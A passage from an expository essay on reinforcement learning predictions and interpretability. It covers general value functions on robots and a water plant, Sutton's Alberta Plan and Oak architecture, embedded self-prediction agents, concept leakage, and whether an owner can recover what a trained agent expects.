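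This is good evidence that a robot can learn a thousand "what if" predictions at once on a desktop computer. It is weaker evidence that the predictions were right, because the robot never followed the thousand policies to test them. The estimated error can fall to zero even when the predictions are poor, if the features leave out information the predictions need.

### A recent test at a water-treatment plant

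Those robots made predictions using weighted sums of fixed features. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, trained neural networks with more than 700,000 weights on data from a drinking-water plant. The plant records 480 readings a second, of which 185 vary. River water changes with the weather and the seasons, sensors get dirty, and staff sometimes shut the plant down, so a predictor's inputs don't include everything that will affect the next reading.

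When the networks trained on four days of data and made predictions for the fifth, learning during that day made little difference. Janjua and colleagues next trained and tuned networks on data from November and tested them on about 1,000 seconds of data from the first week of December. A frozen network and one that kept learning both started with predictions far from the right values for water temperature and the pressure on the filter, but the one that kept learning corrected its error.

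Janjua and colleagues also compared GVFs with ordinary forecasts of a reading exactly 100 seconds ahead. The GVFs had lower normalized error on all five sensors shown, but they warn that the two scores aren't directly comparable. A GVF's target is smoother because it averages over future readings.

The experiment replayed recorded data in order, and the networks had no control over the plant. It involved only one policy, the way the plant already ran. It shows that GVFs work with neural networks on messy industrial data, and that frozen predictions can go out of date within weeks. It doesn't test whether such a network can answer many "what if" questions.

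### Why low error isn't enough

An agent that learns thousands of predictions needs a way to choose which to keep. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, argue that the obvious method, judging predictions by their error, can select the wrong ones. Kearney and Pilarski had already encountered this problem with their robotic arm. The 2020 paper explains it with a simpler case and shows what happens when other predictions depend on a bad one.

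In one thought experiment, a signal switches between 0 and 1, and two predictors estimate its discounted future total with γ = 0.3. The first predictor's estimate rises before each rise in the signal and falls before each fall. The second predictor repeats the signal's last value, so it always changes too late, but it has the lower total error.

For example, suppose a touch sensor reads 0 for 50 steps and 1 for 50 steps, and the task is to predict the next reading. A predictor that repeats the last reading is wrong only at the two changes, so its squared errors add up to 2. Another predicts both changes but is off by 0.2 on every step, so its squared errors add up to 100 × 0.04 = 4. By this measure the first predictor is twice as good, but a robot needs the second to avoid a collision.

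Kearney and colleagues then built a version of the problem in the video game Minecraft. An agent moved around a square pen, 30 blocks on each side, and received an image of what was in front of it and a signal for whether it was touching something. A basic GVF predicted whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. Two further GVFs predicted whether it would touch something if it turned left or right before reaching out, using the basic GVF's prediction as their cumulant.

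The basic prediction had two versions. One used features based on 100 pixels of the image. The other used a single feature that was always on, so it couldn't distinguish one place from another and could only rise after a touch and then fall. Over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 runs, the single-feature version had the lower error on a measure from White's thesis, which is closely related to the one White and colleagues used for their thousand policies.

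The measure tracks how much a predictor could still improve using the features it has. A predictor with one constant feature can only raise or lower all its predictions together, so errors in opposite directions cancel and the score can be low even if almost every prediction is wrong.

The predictions that depended on the blind version were wrong. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, the wall ended up on its right. But with the blind version, the agent expected a wall on its right before it had turned, and one on its left while it was turning away from the wall. The measured error was only slightly higher for these predictions than for the good ones. The experimenters could still see the failure because the pen was so simple that they knew the right answers.

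Kearney and colleagues propose looking at how the agent learns as well as at its errors. They give each feature its own step size, which the agent adjusts as it learns. The step size grows when successive updates to the feature's weight point the same way and shrinks when they alternate. A feature that matters to the prediction and whose weight has settled should therefore have a large weight and a small step size, so they score each feature by the size of its weight divided by its step size, |*w*|/α.

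Step sizes alone separated the good left and right predictions from the bad ones, shrinking with learning in the good ones and staying at about 0.25 in the bad ones. They didn't clearly separate the two basic predictions, but the combined score did. The agent can calculate this score during learning without knowing the right answers, which would make it practical for a robot with thousands of GVFs.

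So far the evidence comes from one simple world and a deliberately poor competitor, a predictor with a single constant feature. Such a predictor is easy to spot by inspection, and a harder test would use predictors that are partly informative. The score also depends on units, since measuring energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours makes the weights a thousand times larger. That doesn't matter when comparing two answers to the same question, as Kearney and colleagues did, but it makes answers to different questions hard to rank.

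A demon can also have relevant features for a question that isn't worth asking. The Critterbot's magnetometer could pick up the data servers in the next room. A demon might find stable, relevant features for predicting that reading and get an excellent score, but this wouldn't help an owner who wants to know whether the robot will reach its dock.

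## How much of an Alberta Plan agent a person could query

People chose the signals that the robots in these experiments learned to predict. The Alberta Plan describes an agent that would choose many of these signals itself, and its owner might not recognise them. Sutton and colleagues wrote the plan in 2022 to guide five to ten years of research into how intelligence works. They remark that every powerful technology can be abused, but they don't discuss how people would supervise the agent. Their design still determines much of what an owner could find out from the agent.

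### What each part could tell its owner

The plan starts from a "base agent" with four parts: policies, value functions, a transition model, and perception, which updates the agent's state after each observation. The main policy aims at reward, but the agent may have policies with other aims, and each policy has its own value function.

The value functions are the easiest part to query. The owner of the warehouse robot can ask how much reward it expects and get a number in units the owner chose. The owner can also use the policy to see which movement the robot is likely to make next, but not why.

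The transition model looks more useful, because the owner can use it to answer "what if" questions. But it learns from states, not observations, so it predicts only the features that perception has built. If one number in the state is the battery level, the owner can ask what the battery level will be after a move. Another number might be a fading memory of recent bumps multiplied by the brightness of the light, and the owner couldn't make sense of even an accurate prediction of that.

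So the owner can understand the model only as far as they understand perception, which Sutton and colleagues call "perhaps the least well understood" of the four parts. They leave open how an agent should learn it. In a capable agent, perception would presumably be a large neural network, so the owner would still need interpretability tools, such as probes or sparse autoencoders, to work out what the state represents.

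### The twelve steps

The plan sets out twelve steps, which researchers can work on in any order. Steps 1 and 2 cover learning from examples when the right answers keep changing, first with features that people supply and then with features that the system finds. Step 3 applies this to predictions, and step 4 to choosing actions. Steps 5 to 7 adapt prediction, control and planning to tasks that never end. Step 8 combines them in a first prototype, which can predict only one action ahead. Step 9 covers which situations to plan for first. Steps 10 and 11 add longer courses of action, and in step 12 the agent helps another agent, human or machine, make decisions.

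Step 3 covers general value functions (GVFs), which the agent would learn continually, ideally in real time and off-policy. The agent would also build its own features from combinations and traces of older signals. At this step, an owner could ask any question that can be written as a GVF, as with the Critterbot.

Step 5 is narrower, because the cumulant is always the reward. In a task that never ends, the total reward can grow without limit, so the agent learns its average reward per step and predicts how much more or less it will get than that average would give. Suppose the robot usually gets 2 units of reward a minute. If it expects 13 over the next five minutes and its usual rate after that, its value is 13 − 10 = 3, which the owner can read as three units better than usual. The agent could instead predict the total reward for a course of action and how long it will take, and the time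 would also be useful to an owner. But the robot would have no separate prediction of the energy it needs to reach the dock, unless energy affected its reward or somebody added the question. The plan allows extra predictions but doesn't require any for the owner's benefit.

### From a feature to a plan

In step 10 the agent develops its own skills through the plan's STOMP progression: subtask, option, model, planning. An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop following it. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in a grid of 72 cells, where a hallway cell joins two rooms. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, but it gets a reward of −1 for each step in a field between the start and the hallway. The best path goes around the field.

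The progression begins with a feature, in this case one that is 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. The subtask is to collect as much of the ordinary reward as possible and stop where the feature is high. For a feature *i*, stopping in state *s* is worth

$$z^i(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

where $\hat v(s)$ is the estimated value of the state, $x_i(s)$ is the feature, $w_i$ is its current weight in that estimate, and $\bar w_i$ is one of the highest values the weight takes. If a place is worth 4, the feature is 1 there, and its weight is now 0.5 but is sometimes 2, then stopping there counts as 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. The bonus lets the agent prepare for times when the feature matters more. A battery charger, for instance, is worth little to a robot that is fully charged, but it will need to know the way there later.

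The agent then learns an option that solves the subtask. Because the subtask keeps the ordinary rewards, the agent learned to go around the field of negative rewards. Planning with this option was much faster than planning with single moves. An option that took the shortest path to the hallway went through the field, and planning with it was slower than planning with single moves alone.

An owner could question almost every part of this example, because the researchers picked the feature and every feature was a cell on a map. The label "go to the hallway" would still be slightly wrong, because from cells near the goal, the option heads for the goal and stops there. When the researchers raised the bonus weight from 1 to 100, the agent learned to take the shortest path through the field of penalties. The owner therefore needs to know both the feature's name and the size of the bonus to predict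 what an option will do.

Next the agent learns a model of the option, which predicts the reward along the way and the average value of each feature when the option stops. These averages can be hard to interpret. They include a discount for time, so with γ = 0.99, a prediction of 0.9 for the hallway could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in about ten steps or that it has a 90% chance of arriving almost at once. They also don't show which features occur together. Suppose a delivery ends with the dock blocked half the time and with the battery low half the time. Ignoring the discount, the model predicts 0.5 for each, whether the two always occur together or never do.

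This makes no difference to the planner if its value function is a weighted sum of features, but it could matter a lot to a supervisor. A model of every combination would be far too large when there are many features. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead describes planning over options while tracking the probability of reaching the goal, the probability of breaking a constraint, and the timing, all of which a supervisor could use. In one of its examples, a rat has to go round a set of hallways four times to get food, which is a goal people can state in ordinary words.

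In the last stage, planning, the agent considers a situation and, for each option, adds the predicted reward to the value of the predicted end state. It then moves its estimate of the situation's value towards the highest total. An owner could ask which option scored highest and by how much, and the answer would be clear if the options had names.

### Features that nobody has named

Step 11 is the Oak architecture, short for "Options and Knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract of one of Sutton's talks, adds the construction of new features to the start of the progression. A feature can now be the activity of a hidden unit in the agent's neural network, rather than something a person picked out, such as a hallway.

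Suppose the warehouse robot creates feature 41, whose value changes as it drives. The feature helps predict reward, so the agent sets itself the subtask of making its value high. It learns an option for doing this, then a model of the option, which it uses in planning. If the owner asks what the robot is trying to do, the available answer is "raise feature 41". The owner could watch the option run and see that it usually ends near the dock. But the feature might really respond to a draught, or to a pattern of light that the dock has only in the morning.

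Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, compares such abstractions to the way elite athletes think about their movements. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says athletes often have odd private terms for very specific things they do, and sometimes have no name for them at all. An athlete can at least try to explain such a term to a coach, but nothing in Oak trains the agent to explain feature 41.

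Oak also replaces parts that aren't useful. If the model of an option never helps in planning, the agent should eventually delete the model, the option and the subtask, and try another feature. It judges features by how much they help its own learning and planning. An owner might spend weeks working out what a feature means, and the agent might then replace it with a more useful one.

The plan also includes an "option keyboard", which lets the agent combine features as a pianist combines notes in a chord. Sutton and colleagues consider two designs. In one, a chord of two features gives the agent the subtask of making their sum high, so an owner who understood both features would understand the aim. In the other, the agent blends the two options in fixed proportions and learns a model only of the chords it plays, so it might have no prediction for either option alone. In both designs, the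 transition model treats the chord as an arbitrary name.

### An agent that is never finished

Sutton and colleagues want their agent's algorithms to treat every moment alike, a property they call temporal uniformity. The agent has no separate training period. If it learns, plans or creates subtasks at all, it does so on every time step.

This causes a problem for anyone who wants to study the agent after training, because its training never ends. A researcher might show in March that a feature represents the dock door. By June the agent may have replaced the feature or changed the weights that feed into it. Even if the feature stays the same, the owner might have installed another door that looks similar, and the researcher's label would then be too narrow.

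A question about sensor readings keeps its meaning longer than a label for an internal feature does. "How much energy will it take to drive to the dock?" means the same thing as the network changes, as long as the meter still works and the driving policy in the question stays fixed. The right answer may change when the warehouse gets a new floor, but an owner can keep checking predictions against the meter. Explicit predictions have this advantage only when somebody has defined the question in terms of things people can measure.

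A researcher could also copy the agent, freeze the copy and study it. The results would describe the agent as it was when copied, so the researcher would have to repeat the work from time to time. Sutton expects future robots to start as copies of earlier ones and keep learning. Because each copy would have different experiences, a label that worked for one robot might not work for another.

Some labels could last for years. In Oak, every weight has its own step size, which the agent adjusts as it learns. Sutton expects most step sizes to become tiny, so that a new example changes only a small part of the network. An inspector could use these step sizes to decide which labels to recheck first, much as Kearney and colleagues used step sizes to judge predictions. They would be only a rough guide, because a feature can change when the features that feed into it change, and under the plan's first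 step a small step size can also mean that a feature is irrelevant.

### Networks that stop learning

An agent like this needs a neural network that can keep learning indefinitely, which ordinary networks have trouble doing. They can forget, meaning that learning something new damages what they learned earlier. They can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things.

Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to the second problem in *Nature* in 2024. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, they found that networks tended to lose plasticity after long training on changing data, and that smaller networks lost it sooner. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps the usual training method but regularly gives new random weights to units with little activity. Sutton argues that networks lose plasticity because ordinary training adds randomness only at the start, and the resulting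 variety runs out.

It remained unclear whether language models trained on real text had the same problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the sequence with fresh text. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which it hadn't seen before, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original.

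All the models, which ranged from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse right after the first round, while a model with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. The size of the effect was modest, and differences between the languages often hid it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

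$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. But this estimate extends the formula well beyond the largest model it was based on, and frontier models are larger still.

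Three of the smaller models also got worse at learning Vietnamese when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so the decline didn't depend on switching languages. The researchers examined the networks for a cause and found several changes, including a layer in one model where more than 95% of the units were nearly inactive. None of the changes matched the decline in every model.

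Continual backpropagation helps an agent learn, but it could also make the agent harder to interpret, because a unit's old label no longer applies once the unit is restarted. However, the method restarts units that were contributing little, so the lost labels may be the ones an owner needs least.

### How much of the agent exists

Sutton regards reliable continual deep learning, step 2 of the plan, as the main gap. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* reports his view that Oak is out of reach without it. The blogger galtay's notes on Sutton's 2025 talk list eight processes that would run in parallel in Oak. Sutton's grades for his progress on them ranged from "seems done" to having many ideas but no specific proposal.

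In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build the architecture. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, their first research post presented NetworkIDBD, a method that adjusts how much a network learns from each signal. In their tests, it learned the real pattern in data where standard training also fit the noise. This result covers only one component, and the company is still far from its goal of a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts.

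Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field had learned a model and then planned with it. The agent in the two-room grid is a counterexample, since it learned its models from 50,000 random moves and then planned with them. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system had discovered for itself. The grid doesn't contradict this narrower claim, because people had chosen the hallway. For the same reason, we can't use the grid to judge whether an agent's own features would make sense to its owner.

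Simpler forms of continual learning are already in use. As Javed understands it, the code editor Cursor collects data from many users and then updates its autocomplete model in one large batch. He and Sutton want an agent to learn from a single stream of experience without damaging what it already knows. Javed doesn't think developers could get this by applying the new methods to an existing language model. The network would have to learn its step sizes along with everything else, so they would need to train a new one from scratch.

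## Predictions an agent reports and predictions it acts on

An owner who can read an agent's predictions may still not know whether the agent uses them. In most of the robot experiments above, the agent learned its GVFs alongside its policy, but the policy did not have to use them. Developers can instead build an agent that must use its GVFs to choose an action.

Suppose the warehouse robot can turn left or right at a junction to get to the dock. An added output predicts that the trip will take 6 units of energy by the left aisle and 10 by the right. The robot is rewarded only for speed, and it turns left because fewer people walk there. The trip takes 6 units, so the owner wrongly concludes that the robot is choosing the left aisle to save energy. The owner then lays a new floor in the right aisle, which cuts the energy needed there to 4 units without making the robot any faster. After a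 few trips the output correctly predicts 4, but the robot still turns left because it doesn't use the energy prediction to choose.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) has a similar example of an agent that navigates by signs. The agent uses the directions on the signs and ignores the distances, but an observer can use the distances to predict how much reward the agent will collect.

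*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates policies that are interpretable by design from explanations that researchers produce after training. A general value function fits neither description if the policy doesn't use it, even if the agent has learned it from the start of training.

### What predictions beside the policy can explain

Developers can add predictions to a finished agent without changing it. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues did this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) for a simulated taxi that had to deliver a passenger before running out of fuel. An ordinary GVF adds up a signal over time, which hides when things happen, so they split it into the probability of each event at each future step. The predictions showed that with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger at step 4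 or 5 and finish by about step 10. They also showed that with 9 units it would refuel first, a threshold nobody had programmed.

Ruggeri and colleagues also compare the taxi's choice with an alternative, and treat the difference as the reason for the choice. But the difference only shows why the choice is good, which is a fair guide to why a near-optimal policy like theirs made it. If a badly trained taxi drove past the petrol station, accurate predictions would show that it was going to run out of fuel, but not why it drove past.

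The comparison also depends on predictions about actions the taxi doesn't take. Mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, but the largest errors were much higher. For the probability of a move, the largest error averaged 0.28 for the actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for the actions it didn't choose.

### The embedded self-prediction model

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, put the predictions inside the decision. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model calculates the value of action *a* in state *s* as

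$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C(\hat Q_F(s,a))$$

Here *F* is a list of cumulants that people have chosen, such as the energy used on each step. $\hat Q_F(s,a)$ is a list of GVF predictions, one for each cumulant, of what will happen if the agent takes action *a* and then follows its own policy. The combining function $\hat C$ is a neural network that turns this list into one number, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. The network's only input is the list of predictions, so two actions with identical predictions get the same number.

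If a designer used the reward as the only cumulant, the GVF would be the ordinary value function, and the agent could learn well but would explain nothing. Explanations are useful only if the cumulants divide the future into parts that people understand.

The training method adapts deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network learns the values of actions from stored experience:

1. The agent usually takes its highest-valued action and sometimes a random one. It stores the state, action, reward *r*, cumulants *F* and next state *s*′.
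2. It draws a random batch of stored steps. For each one, an older, frozen copy of both networks picks the best next action, *a*′.
3. The GVF network moves its predictions towards $F + \gamma\,\hat Q_F^{\text{old}}(s',a')$.
4. The combining network moves its value towards $r + \beta\,\hat Q^{\text{old}}(s',a')$, where β is the discount on reward. This update leaves the GVF network alone.
5. After every *K* updates, the agent replaces the frozen copy with the current networks.

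The restriction in step 4 prevents errors about reward from changing the GVF network, so training doesn't push the network to distort an energy forecast for more reward.

The model is circular, since the predictions are about a policy that depends on the predictions. Suppose the robot predicts that the right aisle will use 10 units of energy because it expects to take a steep ramp afterwards. If the combining function starts to penalise energy use more heavily, the robot will avoid the ramp, and the correct prediction falls to 7. That may make the right aisle the better choice, which changes the policy again. The frozen copy slows this cycle by keeping the policy that the predictions describe fixed for *K* updates.

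Lin and colleagues prove that if the agent uses tables instead of neural networks, then for any tolerance ε there is an interval *K* for which, with probability 1, the policy becomes optimal and every prediction ends up within ε of the truth. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent has to keep trying every action in every state, and its step sizes have to shrink at a suitable rate.

The cumulants also have to meet a condition called Bellman sufficiency. The combining table uses a rule *h* that puts similar lists of predictions in the same entry. Let $\hat Q_F^+$ be the predictions after one exact update, and let $B[\hat Q]$ be the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. For any two pairs of a state and an action, (*s*, *a*) and (*x*, *y*), the condition is

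$$h(\hat Q_F^+(s,a)) = h(\hat Q_F^+(x,y)) \;\Rightarrow\; B[\hat Q](s,a) = B[\hat Q](x,y)$$

The condition requires choices with the same predictions to have the same value. If the robot predicts only energy use, the condition fails when a trip to the dock takes as much energy as a trip to a dead end. It has to hold for any predictions the model might make, not just the final ones, so it would be hard for a designer to check. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but ordinary DQN has no general guarantee either.

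### A choice explained in numbers

Suppose an ESP robot predicts its chance *p* of reaching the dock, the energy *e* it will use, and the number of bumps *n*. It combines these predictions with a simple function, *p*(20 − *e*) − 5*n*. At a junction, the function gives aisle two a value of 8.5 and aisle four a value of 5.5, so the robot takes aisle two. The owner wants to know where the difference of 3.0 comes from.

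If the combining function were a weighted sum, the owner could multiply each difference in the predictions by its weight. Here the effect of energy depends on the chance of arriving, so it has no single weight. Lin and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope of the combining function along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions, $X_b$, to the chosen action's, $X_a$:

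$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial x_i}\big(X_b + u\,(X_a - X_b)\big)\,du$$

The slope for the chance of arriving is 20 − *e*. It falls from 14 to 10 along the line, so its average is 12. The slope for energy is −*p*, which goes from −0.5 to −0.9 and averages −0.7.

| Prediction | Aisle two | Aisle four | Difference | Average slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the dock | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 12 | +4.8 |
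| Energy | 10 | 6 | +4 | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Bumps | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −5 | +1.0 |

The contributions add up to 3.0, the whole difference between the two values. Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property sound.

With dozens of predictions, the full table would overwhelm most people. A minimal sufficient explanation includes the fewest reasons in favour that together outweigh all the reasons against. Here the reasons against total 2.8, and the better chance of arriving contributes 4.8, so it is enough alone. The explanation is then that the robot takes aisle two because it is more likely to arrive that way, even though the trip will use more energy.

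### Three games and the flaws they exposed

Lin and colleagues compared ESP agents with two ordinary DQN agents, one of which had the same network structure as the ESP agents but no GVF training. They trained each agent ten times. All the agents reached about the same performance after similar amounts of experience in Lunar Lander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, and Cart Pole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart.

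The third game, Tug of War, is a strategy game that the researchers built in StarCraft II. Players buy units that attack along two lanes. They can have thousands of possible actions, and the only reward is for winning. An ESP agent with 17 cumulants learned to win nearly every game against its training opponent. The DQN agent with the same structure consistently failed to learn, probably because all its information had to pass through a layer of 17 numbers that had no direct training signal. A DQN agent with 131 numbers in that layer did learn, but more slowly than the ESP agent. The ESP agents also had an advantage because the cumulants gave them information that the DQN agents didn't receive.

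The researchers checked the predictions by simulating what followed from a set of test states. The average errors were small by the end of training. In Cart Pole, the errors rose at first because an untrained agent drops the pole almost immediately, which leaves little to predict. Despite the low average error, the 131-cumulant agent sometimes made absurd predictions, such as a negative number of surviving units.

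Many of the explanations made sense. For example, when the spacecraft was falling fast and spinning clockwise, the agent preferred its main engine to its left engine, which would have made the spin worse. The difference in the predicted chance of a safe landing was enough to explain the preference.

Other explanations exposed flaws in the agents' decisions. With the cart near the right edge and moving right, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the edge. In the mirror-image state it should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the nearby edge. The explanation showed that the angle of the pole had outweighed the danger of the edge. In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent had enough money to defend its bottom lane but bought only one building there and lost. It had predicted that spending more would protect the lane, but it gave more weight to the damage it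 expected to do later in the top lane.

Someone watching the agent play could have spotted both mistakes. The explanations also showed that the agent had detected the threat to its bottom lane but given it too little weight. Lin and colleagues suspect that the agents had rarely or never met such situations in training, but they don't report retraining them to find out. They also chose the examples themselves and judged the examples by whether they agreed with common sense. They left it to future work to test whether explanations help other people find flaws.

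### Who chooses the cumulants

An ESP agent can explain its choices only in terms of the cumulants people give it. Lin and colleagues reply that designers often have suitable ones already, in the variables that define a task's states and rewards. The usual alternative, a heat map of the parts of an image that affected the decision, leaves people to guess what the highlighted parts mean. Their reply is good for games and many industrial machines, but weaker for an agent with broad tasks, whose designers can't list in advance everything that might matter.

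Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of concepts. Their algorithm takes a bank of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a paddle is past a certain point, and an estimate of each action's value in each state. It picks a limited number of concepts so that states with the same answers have similar action values. In their tests, it recovered sets that people had chosen by hand, and agents using its selections did at least as well as agents using the hand-chosen sets.

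They also prove that if action values differ by at most ε between states that share the same concepts, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in reward. This limit can be too loose to help. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it is 200, but an agent that earns between 0 and 1 on each step can't collect more than 100 in total. People or a language model also have to write the bank of concepts. The concepts describe the present state, so the method would need adapting to choose cumulants for predictions about the future.

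### When the combining function is hard to read

The combining function in Tug of War was a four-layer network, so an owner might understand every prediction and still not know how the agent weighs them. Integrated gradients gives an exact total, but how it divides that total depends on following a straight-line path. In the junction example, the chance of arriving contributed +4.8 and energy −2.8. If we instead change the chance of arriving first and the energy second, the contributions are +5.6 and −3.6. Both divisions add up to the correct total, so we can't choose between them on soundness alone.

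A simpler combining function avoids this problem. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024), the agent predicts its discounted reward on each of the next *N* steps, plus the total for all later steps, and adds these predictions to get an action's value. In one example, a drone can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the values are similar, 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The separate predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for going up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for going down, which shows that the drone prefers to go down because the rewards come sooner.

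Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this form, and the new agents scored about as well as the originals. The researchers didn't have to choose cumulants or interpret a combining network. But the agents predict only when reward will arrive, and an owner may want to know what the agent expects to happen to the people in the aisle.

### What a prediction can carry besides its label

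Even when the combining function is readable, a prediction may contain information that its label doesn't mention. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people have named and then compute an answer from those predictions. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. During training, the model's score for tumour grade can come to encode clues about spread as well. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

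This is called leakage. A concept leaks information about the answer if the model's score for the concept, $\hat C_i$, reveals more about the answer *Y* than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Leakage can be hard to notice because the concepts may still be accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

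The warehouse robot could do something similar. If it predicted 6.01 units of energy when the aisle was busy and 6.02 when it was clear, the owner would read both as 6, but the combining function could tell them apart. Leakage is a greater danger when a single training process rewards a network for both accurate concepts and a good final answer. An ESP agent has some protection, because only errors about the cumulants train its GVF network. But the GVF network's small remaining errors might still happen to vary with something useful, and the combining function could learn to exploit them.

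One remedy is to pass on less detail. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that reduce each concept to yes or no before computing the answer. Rounding the energy forecast to whole units would likewise remove the hidden difference, though it would also remove real differences smaller than one unit.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is harmless and often necessary, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model that has no concept for scales can't reliably recognise reptiles unless information about scales gets through some other way. The paper proposes judging a model by whether its answers improve when people correct its concepts. This test makes sense if the aim is accurate answers. An overseer who wants to know the reason for a choice has more cause to object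 to leakage, since the leaked information can affect the choice without appearing in the explanation.

Researchers could also test an ESP agent by replacing its predictions with totals measured in simulation and checking whether it still prefers the same action. If tiny corrections often reversed clear preferences, the combining function would probably be using something other than the labeled quantities. Lin and colleagues don't report this test.

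*Prism* (2026) reports a cruder test on an agent that plays Go and chooses its moves through a set of concepts. The researchers took 500 positions and replaced each position's concept with five alternatives in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials, so the concepts do affect the agent's decisions. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves under one concept, C16, with random legal moves, its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%. An owner would learn from this that C16 is important, but not what it means.

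### Showing predictions to people

In *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022) point out that a GVF's cumulant, policy and discount specify what it predicts, but not why the prediction has its current value. If the GVF is a weighted sum of understandable features, the weights explain the value. If it is a neural network, someone has to interpret the network. Similarly, an ESP agent can show that it chose aisle two because it predicted a 0.9 chance of arriving, but not why it predicted 0.9.

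Kearney, Günther and Pilarski want agents to assess their own predictions before sharing them. An agent can track how much the outcomes vary, whether its errors are unusually large, and how much it is still learning. The robot could then report that it expects to use 10 units of energy, and that this forecast has become unreliable since the new floor was installed.

Several experiments have studied people working with machines that make predictions. People who used a prosthetic arm that switched functions automatically distrusted it when they couldn't see the predictions behind the switching. When the researchers displayed the raw predictions, people could understand them and use them to make decisions. In another experiment, people controlled a robotic third arm and felt a vibration that represented the arm's predicted motor torque, a sign of an approaching collision. They positioned the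 arm more precisely with the vibration than without it.

The prosthetic arm acted on its predictions, so displaying them helped explain its actions. With the third arm, the person made the decisions, so there was no machine choice to explain. An accurate prediction learned alongside the policy would inform the person's decisions just as well.

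## Whether knowledge can be recovered from a finished agent

In every case so far, somebody either built the agent's predictions in or trained them afterwards. The owner of the warehouse robot may have a finished robot with no such outputs and still want to know what it expects to happen if it turns left. Research on whether this is possible seems to conflict. One group proved that nobody can recover an agent's expectations from its values. Another proved that a capable agent's choices reveal how its environment works. A third read an agent's plans from its activations and then changed them. Most of the disagreement comes from the groups' different assumptions about what an investigator can see.

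### When the investigator sees only values

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) studies agents that learn a Q-value for each action in each state. The Q-value is the value of taking that action and then always picking the highest-valued action. The researchers wanted to know which future states explain an agent's preference for one action over another. According to their theorem, nobody can recover these states from the Q-values when an environment has more than one optimal policy.

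The proof is a small example. An agent starts at a fork and can go up or down, with no reward for either move. On either path, it can then finish with a reward of 2 or 1. With no discount, going up and going down are each worth 2. An investigator who sees a value of 2 at the fork can't tell which path the agent expects to take.

The example Yau and colleagues give doesn't support their broad conclusion that no method applied after training could explain what an agent expects. An investigator with the whole table of values and a map of the environment could work out most of what the agent expects. If the agent goes up, its values show that it will then choose the reward of 2 over the reward of 1. Only the choice at the fork is left undetermined, and an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily may have no expectation about that choice to recover. The theorem also doesn't apply when one policy is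 strictly best, although a single value can still correspond to many different futures.

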